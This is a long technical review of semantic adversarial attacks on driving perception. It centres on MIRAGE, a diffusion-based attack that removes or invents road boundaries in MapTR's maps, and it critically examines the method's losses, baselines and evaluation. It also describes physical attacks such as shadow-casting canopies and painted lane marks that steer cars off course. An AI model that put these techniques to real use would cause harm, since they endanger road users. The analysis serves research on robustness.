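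Shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, a single random hue shift was enough to cause a misclassification. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. The search adjusted only two numbers per image, whereas pixel noise can adjust 3,072. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

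Whether a colour shift preserves the label depends on the task. A frog shifted to blue is still a frog, but shifting a red traffic light to green changes its label.

Song and colleagues replaced the fixed recipe with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random code and a class label into an image. Their search adjusts the code until the classifier errs, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting code. Workers who saw one of these images beside a real digit picked out the fake 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the fake was instead made with pixel noise strong enough to fool the same certified classifier about as often, they picked it out 87.6% of the time.

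Their generator, like MIRAGE's, stays fixed during the attack. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that adversarial training, or training the classifier on attacked images, quickly stopped their method. Once the classifier labels the generator's images correctly, the search can find few that fool it. The paper's own attack, which keeps training the generator against the classifier, still worked despite adversarial training.

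Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) described the difference between the two kinds of attack geometrically in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Realistic images fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. In one experiment, they used letters from 1,000 fonts, rotated and distorted by known rules, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary PGD examples left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The closest point on it was almost always the original letter, so the noise contained practically nothing resembling a legitimate variation.

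They then searched on the manifold itself. With $z$ for the code of the original image, $y$ for its label and dec for the decoder that turns codes into images, they solved

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\text{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

This is the same problem that PGD solves, except that the limit applies to changes in the latent code instead of the pixels. The resulting changes, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar, made sense to a person but were much harder to find than noise. To preserve the label, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, so that a search starting from a 5 should not end in a 6. They acknowledge that learned generators only approximate the manifold, and some of their generated letters were malformed.

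They interpreted on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, or mistakes on images the model could have encountered anyway. MIRAGE's search has almost the same form as theirs, but uses a diffusion model in place of the decoder. If their interpretation also holds for maps, a misleading scene that MIRAGE finds is a road safety problem even if nobody ever mounts the attack.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) later gave the attacker control over what changes. They edited one named attribute of a face, such as hair colour, then blended the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces. The blending weights vary by location, which gives the optimiser far more freedom than a single weight would. The attack succeeded 67.7% of the time against a commercial face verification service that the researchers never queried while designing the images.

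Qiu and colleagues also tested street scenes. They inserted an object next to a pedestrian, which made a segmentation model, a model that assigns a class to each pixel, miss the pedestrian. The new object changes the correct labels where it stands, so only the error on the pedestrian counts as an attack.

The claim that standard defences miss semantic attacks also predates MIRAGE. Two 2019 papers tested such attacks on image classifiers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues) made large changes to colour and texture and found them effective against JPEG compression and adversarially trained models. *ColorFool*, which recolours regions of an image within limits based on human colour perception, reported similar robustness to filters.

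Diffusion models later replaced GANs. Xue and colleagues (2023) and Dai, Liang and Xiao (2024), whom Wang and colleagues list as forerunners, used diffusion models to make images that fool classifiers. Takami Sato and colleagues (2024) varied a diffusion model's text prompts until it produced images that object detectors, but not people, recognised as stop signs, a similar idea to boundary injection. In 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the approach to six camera views at once and to a model that outputs a list of lines instead of a class.

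### Markings, projections and shadows on the road

Researchers have attacked lane detection on real roads without using an image generator. Keen Security Lab picked markings by hand for its 2019 Tesla experiment, including a serrated lane line. Jing and colleagues (2021) instead used an optimiser to compute where marks should go in the camera image, then placed them on the road. They too misled Autopilot, but their method requires an attacker to reverse-engineer the system enough to extract its camera and lane images. Boloor and colleagues (2019) changed the path of driving models with plain black lines on the road, which can pass for skid marks.

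*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used a long printed patch on the road to steer a car out of its lane. This is a patch attack by the definitions above, because the printed content can be optimised freely within a fixed area, and the dirty-road appearance is a disguise. The attackers would have to pose as road workers to lay the patch.

Painted marks again make it unclear which map is correct. Unlike a kerb, which is a physical object, a lane divider is only paint that drivers have agreed to obey. If an attacker paints a perfect copy of a lane line, human drivers may follow it too, in which case the model has done no worse than they have. Such an attack is semantic only to the extent that people can tell the line is fake.

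Projected light avoids this problem because it leaves no paint behind. Lou and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which drones or digital billboards project phantom lanes that lane detectors detect as real, but they note that these attacks depend on particular conditions such as darkness.

The most thoroughly tested attack of this kind uses sunlight. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) proposes putting up a canopy with two long slots on private land beside the road. The canopy casts a shadow, and the slots let through two bright stripes that look like lane lines, which the paper calls *negative shadows*. The attacker can vary only a stripe's length, width, angle and distance from the real line.

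A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, searched for values of these four numbers and tested them on three lane detectors. Candidates scored higher when more of the detectors marked more of the stripe as a lane line. All three detectors accepted stripes that were about as wide as real markings (6 to 36 cm), longer than 10 metres and angled less than 15 degrees from the lane.

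The paper attributes this to shadow removal, a preparatory step that supposedly leaves bright areas inside a shadow untouched. However, the experiments as described feed the images straight to the detectors and don't compare results with and without shadow removal. The detectors may simply classify a bright stripe as a lane line because it has the same width and direction as one.

The simulated attack targeted Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. One stripe was not enough, because the car soon returned to following the kerb or the real line. With two parallel stripes, the car treated the gap between them as its lane. With 35-metre stripes, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of cases, which would be 14 of the 15 combinations of speed and scenario.

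The road test used one car, a Honda Civic running Openpilot, which left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The equipment cost less than $250. But the test lane was only 1.6 metres wide and a Civic is about 1.8 metres wide, so the real markings hardly gave the car a normal lane to follow instead of the false one.

The paper also includes a test in which people watched simulated drives and were asked to report anything abnormal. They missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. On the clear day, they reported something abnormal in 14% of the drives without an attack, so the stripes raised the alarm rate by only about six percentage points. The simulated car drove at 10 km/h or less on an empty road, which should have made the stripes easier to notice than in real traffic.

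Among the filters, median blur and added noise stopped almost none of the successful attacks, while JPEG compression at its lowest quality stopped 39 to 45%. Tracking the lanes over several frames stopped 58.5 to 68.0%. These figures are consistent with the 2019 results. Unlike those results, they come from road scenes, though the stripes in this test were computer-generated brightness changes.

According to the paper, more highly automated vehicles should be safer from the attack because they carry an HD map and depend less on lane detection. That protection requires a map made in advance. A vehicle that builds its map from the same cameras has no independent map to check against, so the stripes could be mapped as lane dividers. We don't know whether MapTR would make this error, because the paper covers tests on only lane detectors and Openpilot.

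## How does MIRAGE find a shadow or wet road that misleads the map?

The canopy attack on lane detectors described a stripe by four numbers, so its search could only find stripes. MIRAGE adjusts about 127,000 numbers that together encode the six camera images of a scene, without specifying in advance exactly what the change will look like. An image generator turns the numbers into images, and MapTR turns the images into a map. The attack then follows the gradient back from the map through both networks and shifts the numbers slightly to make the map worse.

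A search with that much freedom could easily produce speckle, a different street, or a road whose kerb has disappeared from the image. Most of the method is designed to prevent these outcomes.

### Noise, latents and captions

MIRAGE's generator is a *diffusion model*, a network trained to estimate the random noise added to real images. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

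A *latent diffusion model* does this with a compressed code, called a latent, instead of pixels. A pretrained autoencoder provides an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that turns an image into a latent and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the public model behind MIRAGE's generator, the latent is a grid with an eighth of the image's height and width and four numbers per cell. An image of 424 by 800 pixels becomes 53 by 100 cells, or 21,200 numbers. Six views make 127,200 numbers, compared with the 6.1 million pixel values that PGD can adjust.

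At noise level $t$, the mixture of a clean latent $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest. To go back down, MIRAGE uses a procedure called DDIM. With $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate of the noise, each step first estimates the clean latent and then mixes it with less noise:

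$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$$

DDIM adds no new randomness at each step, so the same starting point always gives the same picture. Each step is also differentiable, which the attack needs.

*ControlNet* gives a trained diffusion model an extra input with a spatial layout, such as a sketch or a map. It keeps the model's original weights fixed, trains a copy of the first half of the denoising network on the new input, and adds the copy's features to the original network's features.

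*CLIP* consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### MagicDrive, the scene generator

MIRAGE generates its images with MagicDrive, which produces six matching camera views of a street. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built MagicDrive on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They kept its weights fixed and used the nuScenes training scenes to train only the parts they added.

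MagicDrive takes four inputs. A text prompt gives the location, weather and time of day, and camera parameters give each camera's position, angle and lens. Three-dimensional boxes mark vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. A top-down road map shows eight classes, including drivable area, pedestrian crossing, road divider and lane divider. A ControlNet-style branch processes this map. It must learn from examples how the map relates to each camera's view, using the camera parameters and boxes as clues to perspective and road height, because it does not calculate where a kerb should appear in each image.

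To make the views match, Gao and colleagues added *cross-view attention*, which lets the network draw on the views to the left and right while it denoises an image. They also tried using one neighbour and all five other views, and the road score described below ranged only from 58.4 to 59.3. However, that score measures how well a segmentation model recovers the road, so it is only an indirect measure of whether the views match.

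They also tested how closely the generated images follow the map. They generated images for the nuScenes validation layouts and used a segmentation model trained on real images to recover the road. The score is the overlap between the recovered and true areas divided by the total area they cover, with 100 for a perfect match. Generated images scored 61.1 for the road, and real images of the same size scored 72.2. With a second, camera-only model and six map classes, generated images scored 30.2 and real images scored 52.7.

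Part of these gaps may arise because the segmentation models handle generated textures poorly, even where the road is in the right place. Either way, a model trained on real photographs performs worse on MagicDrive's pictures without any attack.

### Three ways a generated scene can go wrong

Wang and colleagues describe three problems with using such a generator for an attack. If it starts from random noise, it produces a street unrelated to the scene the car is in. It may also change the road itself, for example by turning two lanes into one. Finally, a search over its latents may bend buildings or recolour the sky, which no attacker could do on a real road.

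MIRAGE addresses the first problem by starting from the latents of real photographs and adding only a moderate amount of noise. To keep the layout, it gives the generator the scene's true road map. To keep the change realisable, it adds a loss term that uses CLIP to steer the images towards a description such as "a road with shadows".

Wang and colleagues also considered changing the text prompt instead of the latents. The generator receives a prompt as a list of vectors, which a gradient can adjust as it does a latent. In preliminary experiments, this tended to alter the whole scene instead of the road surface, so they dropped the idea. They give no figures. The result is plausible because one prompt describes all six images, while each cell of a latent mainly affects its own small area of one image.

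### One iteration, step by step

Before the search begins, the encoder turns the six photographs into six latents. The program also draws random noise for each view and reuses it throughout the attack. Fresh noise at every step would change the picture even if the latent stayed the same, so each gradient would be computed for a slightly different objective.

Each iteration then goes through the following steps.

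1. Add the current change $\delta$ to each latent. It starts at zero, and no entry may exceed 0.5 in either direction.
2. Mix in the stored noise at 30% of the full range of levels.
3. Denoise with DDIM, under the true road map, the prompt and the camera parameters. A full run would take 20 steps, so this takes the last 6.
4. Decode the six latents into images.
5. Run MapTR on the images and compute the loss.
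6. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of $\delta$. Move each entry by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip it to the limit of 0.5.

MIRAGE applies PGD to the latents and uses the images produced after 30 iterations as the attack. A latent entry that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit of 0.5 after ten iterations. This is a substantial change, since values in Stable Diffusion's latents usually have a standard deviation of about 1.

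For a single number in one latent, the mixing step looks like this. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the two factors in the mixture are about 0.77 and 0.64 at this level. Suppose the number is 0.80, the attack has so far added 0.10, and the stored noise is −0.50. The mixture is then

$$0.77 \times (0.80 + 0.10) + 0.64 \times (-0.50) \approx 0.37$$

If the network estimates the noise as exactly −0.50, its estimate of the clean number is 0.90 and the change is fully preserved. If it estimates −0.45, the result is about 0.86, and roughly 40% of the change is lost. The noise estimate depends on the surrounding cells, the road map and the network's training, so it tends to pull the latent towards what a street usually looks like.

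Wang and colleagues call the encoding stage latent inversion, a term that normally means running DDIM backwards to recover the noise from which the generator would reproduce a given photograph. Their published algorithm is simpler and closely resembles the editing method in *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021). *SDEdit* turned crude paintings into realistic pictures by adding noise until the brushstrokes blurred, then denoising the result. More noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful to the painting, and starting levels between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. MIRAGE's level of 0.3 is at the faithful end of that range, although the two methods' noise levels are only loosely comparable. Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 because higher values moved vehicles and façades, and they leave a systematic test of other values to future work.

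The noise also helps explain why the search might find shadows instead of speckle. Random noise at this strength hides small, irregular changes, and the network replaces them with ordinary detail. DiffPure uses the same procedure to defend against pixel noise. A change that covers many neighbouring cells consistently is more likely to survive. But because the noise is fixed and the gradient passes through the denoiser, the optimiser could also find small changes that survive only with this particular noise. Decoding the final $\delta$ with fresh noise would show whether the result depends on the original noise.

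Even with $\delta$ at zero, the output images differ from the photographs because the network redraws some of the detail. Given MagicDrive's scores above, this alone could cause MapTR to miss some map elements. A proper control would be the same scenes redrawn without an attack. Wang and colleagues' results tables do not include this control, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the search and how much from the generator.

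One attack takes about 8 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. Memory is the main difficulty, because computing a gradient through six denoising steps for six images requires the intermediate results of every layer. MIRAGE discards many of these results and recomputes them when needed. Like most such generators, MagicDrive estimates the noise twice per step, with and without its conditions, and amplifies the difference to strengthen the conditions' effect. As a shortcut, MIRAGE tracks the gradient only through the estimate with conditions, so the gradient is approximate.

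Each scene takes 8 minutes on two processors, so 100 scenes for each of the two goals take about 53 processor-hours. Wang and colleagues report roughly 50 for all their experiments. That leaves no time for the extra runs with text steering, which suggests that those runs covered fewer scenes or that one of the two figures is rough.

### The loss for removing boundaries

For boundary removal, the search minimises

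$$L_{\text{remove}} = \lambda_{\text{conf}}\,\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\max_c \sigma(\hat s_{q,c}) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{spread}}\,\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q\,\text{Spread}(\hat p_q)$$

where $Q$ is the number of slots (50 in standard MapTR), $\hat s_{q,c}$ is the raw score of slot $q$ for class $c$, and $\hat p_q$ are the slot's 20 points. The two $\lambda$ factors set the balance between the terms.

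The first term is the average of the slots' highest scores, so lowering it pushes elements towards the detection threshold, although the threshold does not appear in the loss. The push on each raw score is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 for a score of 0.45 and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. A kerb that MapTR scores at 0.45 therefore gets about five times the push of one scored at 0.95, and its score is also closer to the threshold. The term covers all three classes, so the search lowers the scores of crossings and dividers as well as road boundaries.

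The second term concerns position, which it measures by spread, the mean squared distance of a slot's points from their centre. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the points scatter. The weight $w_q$ is larger for slots with high scores, so this term acts mostly on the elements that are hard to delete with the first term. Spread is a crude measure of error, though. If the model draws a straight kerb 30 metres long instead of 25, the spread rises by 44%, even if every point still lies on the kerb.

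Neither term contains the true map, so the loss also falls when the generator has removed the kerb from the picture.

### The loss for inventing a boundary

For boundary injection, the attacker picks a position, such as a line across the lane six metres ahead. The program selects the slots whose points are centred closest to that position and minimises

$$L_{\text{inject}} = \sum_k \text{BCE}(\hat s_{k,\text{boundary}}, 1) + \sum_k \|\hat p_k - p^*\|^2 + \gamma\,L_{\text{suppress}}$$

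where $k$ runs over the selected slots and $p^*$ is the list of 20 points on the false boundary.

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, here $-\ln\sigma(\hat s)$, which penalizes a boundary score below 1. The penalty is 3.0 for a score of 0.05, 1.2 at the threshold of 0.3, and 0.1 for a score of 0.9. The loss pushes on the raw score with strength $1-\sigma$, so the push is strongest for idle slots. For a slot at 0.05 it is 0.95, about twenty times the push from the removal loss before weighting.

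The middle term moves the 20 points into place, and the last term lowers the scores of competing elements. Without the middle term, the search might raise the score of a slot whose points lie somewhere harmless.

If the selection rule considers only the distance ahead of the car, a real kerb that runs from 5 metres behind the car to 17 metres ahead would qualify, because its centre is 6 metres ahead. The search would then try to swing that existing boundary across the lane instead of creating a new one. A planner might still brake, but the map would also lose a real boundary.

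### Steering towards a shadow

Neither loss has anything to do with shadows or water. That is the job of the CLIP term, which Wang and colleagues add with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. Let $V$ be CLIP's image network and $T$ its text network. The term compares the change in the image with a target text:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = 1 - \cos(d_{\text{img}}, d_{\text{target}}) + 0.5\,\max(0, \cos(d_{\text{img}}, n))$$

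$$d_{\text{img}} = V(x_{\text{adv}}) - V(x_{\text{gt}}), \qquad d_{\text{target}} = T(\text{target prompt})$$

where $x_{\text{gt}}$ is the original photograph and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked version. The target prompts are "a road with shadows" and "a wet road surface". The vector $n$ comes from a description of unwanted changes, "distorted cars, warped buildings, unnatural sky", and the last part of the loss is a penalty for moving that way.

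The idea comes from *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), but the formula there uses two texts. It takes the difference between them, such as "Cat" minus "Dog", and the method changes the image in the same direction. The formula that Wang and colleagues print has only one text, so it compares a change in the image with the full meaning of the phrase.

Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, one for how much something resembles a road and one for how much shadow it has. If "a road" is (4, 0) and "a road with shadows" is (4, 1), the difference between them is (0, 1), which represents only shadow. The table gives the cosine for two possible changes to the image.

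| Change to the image | Compared with the difference | Compared with the full phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Adds shadow: (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Looks more like a road: (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.97 |

In this toy case, the printed formula favours making the picture more road-like over adding a shadow. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the imbalance may be much smaller. The code may also subtract a second text that the paper omits. The paper describes the code as available for validation, but in mid-May 2026 WiSeR-Lab's *MIRAGE* repository held a single commit and the words "Code Coming Soon".

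Gal and colleagues also warn about optimising towards a single text. When they trained a generator that way, it learned to raise CLIP's similarity score through tiny pixel changes, without producing the intended content. They attribute this to the lack of anything keeping the images realistic, as a fixed generator would. MIRAGE's generator is fixed, so it has some protection. But MIRAGE optimises each scene separately, so it lacks their other safeguard, which was training one set of weights to score well with CLIP on a great many images at once.

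Even a formula that isolates shadow would only measure resemblance. A real shadow needs an object that blocks the sun, its direction has to fit the time of day, and it leaves the lane lines visible. CLIP doesn't test for any of these conditions, and nothing in the loss prevents a dark area that hides the lane line completely or a shadow that points towards the sun. Because CLIP compares whole images, it may also miss a kerb that has moved by half a metre.

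The term is also optional. The main figures for boundary injection come from runs without it, so no text steered those images towards a shadow or a wet road. In tests with the term, the attack worked about as well or slightly better.

### Does the road stay the same in all six pictures?

Erasing or drawing a kerb can lower the loss, which constantly pushes the search towards changing the road itself. In Wang and colleagues' paper, an example image made without the layout condition or text steering shows altered lane markings.

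MIRAGE keeps its latents fairly close to those of a real photograph, so its output should still follow the true layout better than MagicDrive's ordinary output, which starts from pure noise. The road map also helps, but it is only one influence on the noise estimate. Even in MagicDrive's own tests, which involved no adversarial optimiser, the recovered road overlapped imperfectly with the map.

MIRAGE also uses the generator in conditions that those tests do not cover. Its images are 424 by 800 pixels, while Gao and colleagues tested 224 by 400 and 272 by 736. Wang and colleagues list the map, the prompt and the camera parameters as inputs, but not the object boxes, which give MagicDrive its clues about road height.

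Each camera view has its own $\delta$, so a shadow in the front image need not continue in the front-left one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the changes still come out coherent, because MapTR combines all six views into one map and the gradient from that map reaches every view. However, that gradient only coordinates the effect on the map. If half a shadow in one image and none in the next causes larger errors in MapTR's map than a complete shadow, the search will move towards the half shadow.

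Cross-view attention should help, provided the program denoises all six views together, but the printed algorithm processes them one at a time and lists no exchange between neighbouring views.

A contradiction between neighbouring camera views is directly visible only where they overlap. Gao and colleagues report that five of the nuScenes cameras cover about 70 degrees each and the rear one covers 120. The total is 470 degrees, 110 more than a full circle, so neighbouring views overlap by about 18 degrees on average. But a long shadow across the road beside the car would pass through at least one of these overlaps, and an attacker who wanted to reproduce it would have to choose which of the two pictures to follow.

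### What a newer generator could change

Gao and colleagues report that MagicDrive, which dates from 2023, makes night scenes brighter than real ones and cannot produce weather that is missing from nuScenes. A search through its latents is therefore confined to roughly the conditions in that dataset. With a generator trained on more varied driving, the same search could reach snow, low sun in other countries or unfamiliar road surfaces, provided the attacked map model accepts the same camera arrangement.

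A generator that builds a 3D scene would resolve the inconsistencies between camera views. *MagicDrive3D* (2024) first generates a multi-camera video, using the same kinds of conditions as MagicDrive. It then fits a 3D scene to the frames with Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small, coloured blobs that can be rendered from any camera. If the attack changed the colours of the blobs on the road instead of six separate latents, a shadow would appear at the same place on the asphalt in every view.

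The same scene would also show what happens as the car moves. MIRAGE optimises the attack for a single moment, so a shadow that deletes a kerb from the map at one position may fail two metres further on. With video or a 3D scene, the loss could cover several seconds, and the attack would have to work throughout. This would make the optimisation harder and require more computing power, when computing the gradient through six still images already occupies two large graphics processors.

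Better pictures alone would not establish that the layout is unchanged or that a shadow is physically possible. A 3D scene could establish both if the attacker fixes the geometry and the paint and lets the search move only the sun or an object that blocks it. The kerb then stays where it was, and the renderer calculates the shadow. However, the search would be much narrower, with a number of variables closer to the canopy's four than to MIRAGE's 127,000.

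## How many boundaries do the attacks remove or invent, and what does the planner then do?

Wang and colleagues drew 100 random scenes from the nuScenes validation set for boundary removal and 100 for boundary injection. In each scene they attacked a single moment, ran MapTR on the altered images, counted the road boundaries that scored above 0.3, and gave the map to a path-search planner. They tested pixel PGD and AdvPatch in the same way. The last three columns of the table are percentages of scenes and are defined below.

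| Attack | Boundaries per scene | Change | Off-road rate | False-stop rate | Path cost rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boundary removal* | | | | | |
| No attack | 8.14 | | | | |
| Pixel PGD | 2.28 | −72.0% | 55% | 34% | 95% |
| AdvPatch | 6.58 | −19.2% | 39% | 20% | 95% |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | −57.7% | 52% | 33% | 96% |
| *Boundary injection* | | | | | |
| No attack | 8.97 | | | | |
| Pixel PGD | 7.15 | −20% | 11% | 25% | 92% |
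| AdvPatch | 8.91 | −1% | 3% | 5% | 87% |
| MIRAGE | 10.89 | +21% | 15% | 33% | 93% |

### Boundaries lost and gained

MIRAGE removes an average of 4.70 boundaries per scene, compared with 5.86 for PGD and 1.56 for AdvPatch. Its search is confined to images that a generator can draw, yet it removes about 80% as many boundaries as PGD's pixel noise.

In the injection tests, MIRAGE adds 1.88 boundaries per scene, while PGD lowers the count by 1.82 and AdvPatch lowers it by 0.06. The 1.88 figure assumes a baseline of 9.01 boundaries without an attack, but the table of defence results gives 8.97, a difference of four boundaries in 100 scenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that only MIRAGE can inject boundaries and that PGD and AdvPatch fail entirely.

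That conclusion is too strong, because the counts are net totals. If an attack deletes three real kerbs and creates one false barrier across the lane, it scores −2, although the attacker wanted that barrier. The injection loss partly rewards this, because one of its terms lowers the scores of competing elements. PGD may have placed some barriers while it destroyed other boundaries. MIRAGE's total rises, so it must produce extra boundary detections, but we can't tell from the total where they are. A direct test would measure how often a boundary appears near the chosen line, six metres ahead of the car, but the results tables don't include this for any of the three attacks.

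The removal counts have a similar weakness, because some of the 8.14 road boundaries may be duplicates or false detections that pass the low threshold. Eight is a lot for an area of 30 by 60 metres, since a straight road has two and a plain crossroads four. If two slots cover the same kerb and the attack suppresses one, the count drops by one but the kerb stays in the map. Average precision would help because it matches each prediction to a real element. Lou and colleagues report it for their attacks, but Wang and colleagues do not.

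### Smaller changes and text steering

The main tests allow each latent entry to change by up to 0.5. Wang and colleagues also tried other limits, with and without steering towards "a road with shadows", but on only three scenes. They report these results as percentages, which all fit whole numbers out of 22 for removals and out of 24 for injections. These totals are presumably the numbers of detections in the three scenes, and the table uses them to convert the percentages back to counts.

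| Limit on latent change | Removed, of 22: no text / shadow | Added to 24: no text / shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10 / 10 | 3 / 5 |
| 0.3 | 13 / 12 | 7 / 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 / 13 | 11 / 14 |
| 1.0 | 17 / 16 | 10 / 13 |

A single detection moves these percentages by more than four points. Wang and colleagues point out that shadow steering raises injection from 45.8% to 58.3% at a limit of 0.5, and suggest that MapTR mistakes the lines of shadows on a straight road for boundaries. This may well be right, since bright stripes had that effect on the lane detectors in the canopy study. But the evidence here is three extra detections in three scenes, and at a limit of 0.3 the steered attack added one fewer than the unsteered one.

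In another comparison, removal was 57.7% without text, 57.7% with the shadow prompt and 53.8% with the wet-road prompt. Injection added 1.88, 2.10 and 2.15 boundaries per scene, respectively. Wang and colleagues don't state how many scenes they used for the steered runs.

The removal figures also seem to come from a small sample. They exactly match 15, 15 and 14 out of 26 detections, which would again be about three scenes. Over the full 100 scenes, the first two figures would agree this closely only if the totals differed by at most about one detection in 814. The reported computing time barely covers the main runs, which also suggests a small sample. If so, the apparent loss from steering towards a wet road is one detection. The injection figures can't come from so few scenes, because a gap as small as the one between 23.4% and 23.9% requires at least 167 detections, or nearly 20 scenes.

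Steering at least does not seem to stop either attack.

### What redrawing the scene does on its own

The attack removed 12 of 22 detections at the usual limit, and still removed 10 at a limit of 0.08, which is less than a sixth as large. MapTR may be very sensitive to small, well-aimed changes, or some of the 10 detections may have disappeared only because the generator redrew the photographs.

The results tables don't include a count on scenes redrawn without an attack. This control would distinguish between the two explanations. It needs no gradients, so it would take a small fraction of the eight minutes an attack takes.

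Wang and colleagues' other figures give a rough range for the boundary count after redrawing alone. The removal and injection searches both start from a redrawn scene, and one lowers the count while the other raises it. If both searches work as intended, the count after redrawing alone lies between their results. At a limit of 0.08, that range runs from 45% below the count for the photographs to 12.5% above it, so redrawing could explain anywhere from none to most of the removal effect in these scenes. For injection, the missing control would if anything favour MIRAGE, because if redrawing deletes boundaries, the search must have added more than the surplus of 1.88.

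One defence test suggests that the loss of boundaries from redrawing may be small. DiffPure, like MIRAGE, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues applied it to AdvPatch's injection images, which are ordinary photographs apart from the patches. MapTR then detected an average of 8.96 boundaries per scene, compared with 8.97 in the untouched photographs. The loss could be different for MIRAGE, because DiffPure may use a different generator and less noise. The average could also stay the same if MapTR missed some real boundaries but detected a similar number of false ones.

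### Were the baselines at full strength?

Wang and colleagues call PGD's 72% the white-box upper bound, but it is only what their own PGD run achieved. They give the perturbation limit, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but not the number or size of the steps, which also affect the result. (With MIRAGE's step size of 0.05, a pixel value would reach its limit after two steps, leaving little room for fine adjustment.) More than two boundaries per scene survive, even though PGD can alter every pixel. A longer or better-tuned run might remove them too, and MIRAGE would then look further from the best possible attack.

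For injection, the settings matter even more. According to Wang and colleagues, noise breaks up existing boundaries and is not coherent enough to create new ones. An optimiser with unsuitable steps could give the same result. The final value of PGD's injection loss would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss barely fell, the optimiser failed. If it fell a long way while the boundary count dropped, PGD was probably achieving its objective, and the net count is the wrong measure.

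AdvPatch differs from the original attack in several ways:

| | Lou and colleagues | AdvPatch in the MIRAGE tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | One board, 3 by 2 metres | Two patches of 60 by 120 pixels, in the front and back cameras |
| Position | Search near the start of a bend | Off the road, no search described |
| Scenes | Forks, merges and other asymmetric roads | Random |
| Goal | Straighten or shift a boundary | Remove or add detections |

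The baseline patch is a reasonable size. A camera with a 70-degree field of view and an image 800 pixels wide has a focal length of about 570 pixels, so a board of 3 by 2 metres would look about as large as the patch from 14 to 19 metres away.

The scenes are a bigger disadvantage. In an additional test, Lou and colleagues optimised a patch to make the boundaries wrong without targeting a particular false shape. Boundary AP fell by 12.9 points on asymmetric roads (from 48.9 to 36.0) but by only 6.8 on random ones (from 54.3 to 47.5). By that measure, the patch is about half as effective in random scenes. Detection counts also don't measure what the patch was designed to do, because a boundary that moves two metres still counts as one boundary.

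Wang and colleagues still had good reason to test on random scenes, because an attack that works on any road is more dangerous than one that needs a fork. But the 19.2% then describes a patch far from the conditions that suit it. It also comes from changing less than 1% of the pixels, assuming one patch appears in each of the two cameras, whereas MIRAGE redraws all six images.

Readers could answer most of these questions from the promised code, which is to include both baselines and the planner, but WiSeR-Lab had not released it by mid-May 2026.

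### A planner that pays to cross lines

The planner uses A*, a standard algorithm that finds the cheapest path through a grid. A* repeatedly extends whichever partial path has the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. In Wang and colleagues' version, the grid covers the same 30 by 60 metres as the map, in cells of 0.25 metres. From each cell, the path can continue to any of the eight neighbouring ones. The cost of a path $P$ is roughly

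$$C(P) = \sum_{x \in P} c(x) + 2\,n_{\text{turn}} + 5\,n_{\text{reverse}}$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 for a free cell, 50 for a cell on a lane divider and 200 for a cell on a road boundary. The other two terms are penalties for turning and for driving backwards.

A straight path to a goal 20 metres ahead passes through 80 cells and has a total cost of 80. Crossing a boundary one cell thick adds 199 to that cost, as much as a detour of about 50 metres. Crossing a divider adds 49, as much as a detour of about 12 metres.

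Suppose an attack puts a false boundary 10 metres wide across open ground, 6 metres ahead of the car. To get round it, the path has to swing about 5 metres to the side and back. If a diagonal step costs 1.41, the detour adds about 17 to the path's cost, and the turns add perhaps another 8. The total of about 25 is much less than 199, so the planner swerves.

If the false boundary instead runs from kerb to kerb, it leaves no gap, and the planner has to cross either it or a real boundary. Going straight through the false one usually carries the lowest penalty, so the planner keeps its original course. A production system might well brake instead, which is the kind of emergency stop Wang and colleagues warn about. Their planner cannot show this because it gives every cell a finite penalty, so there is always some path to the goal.

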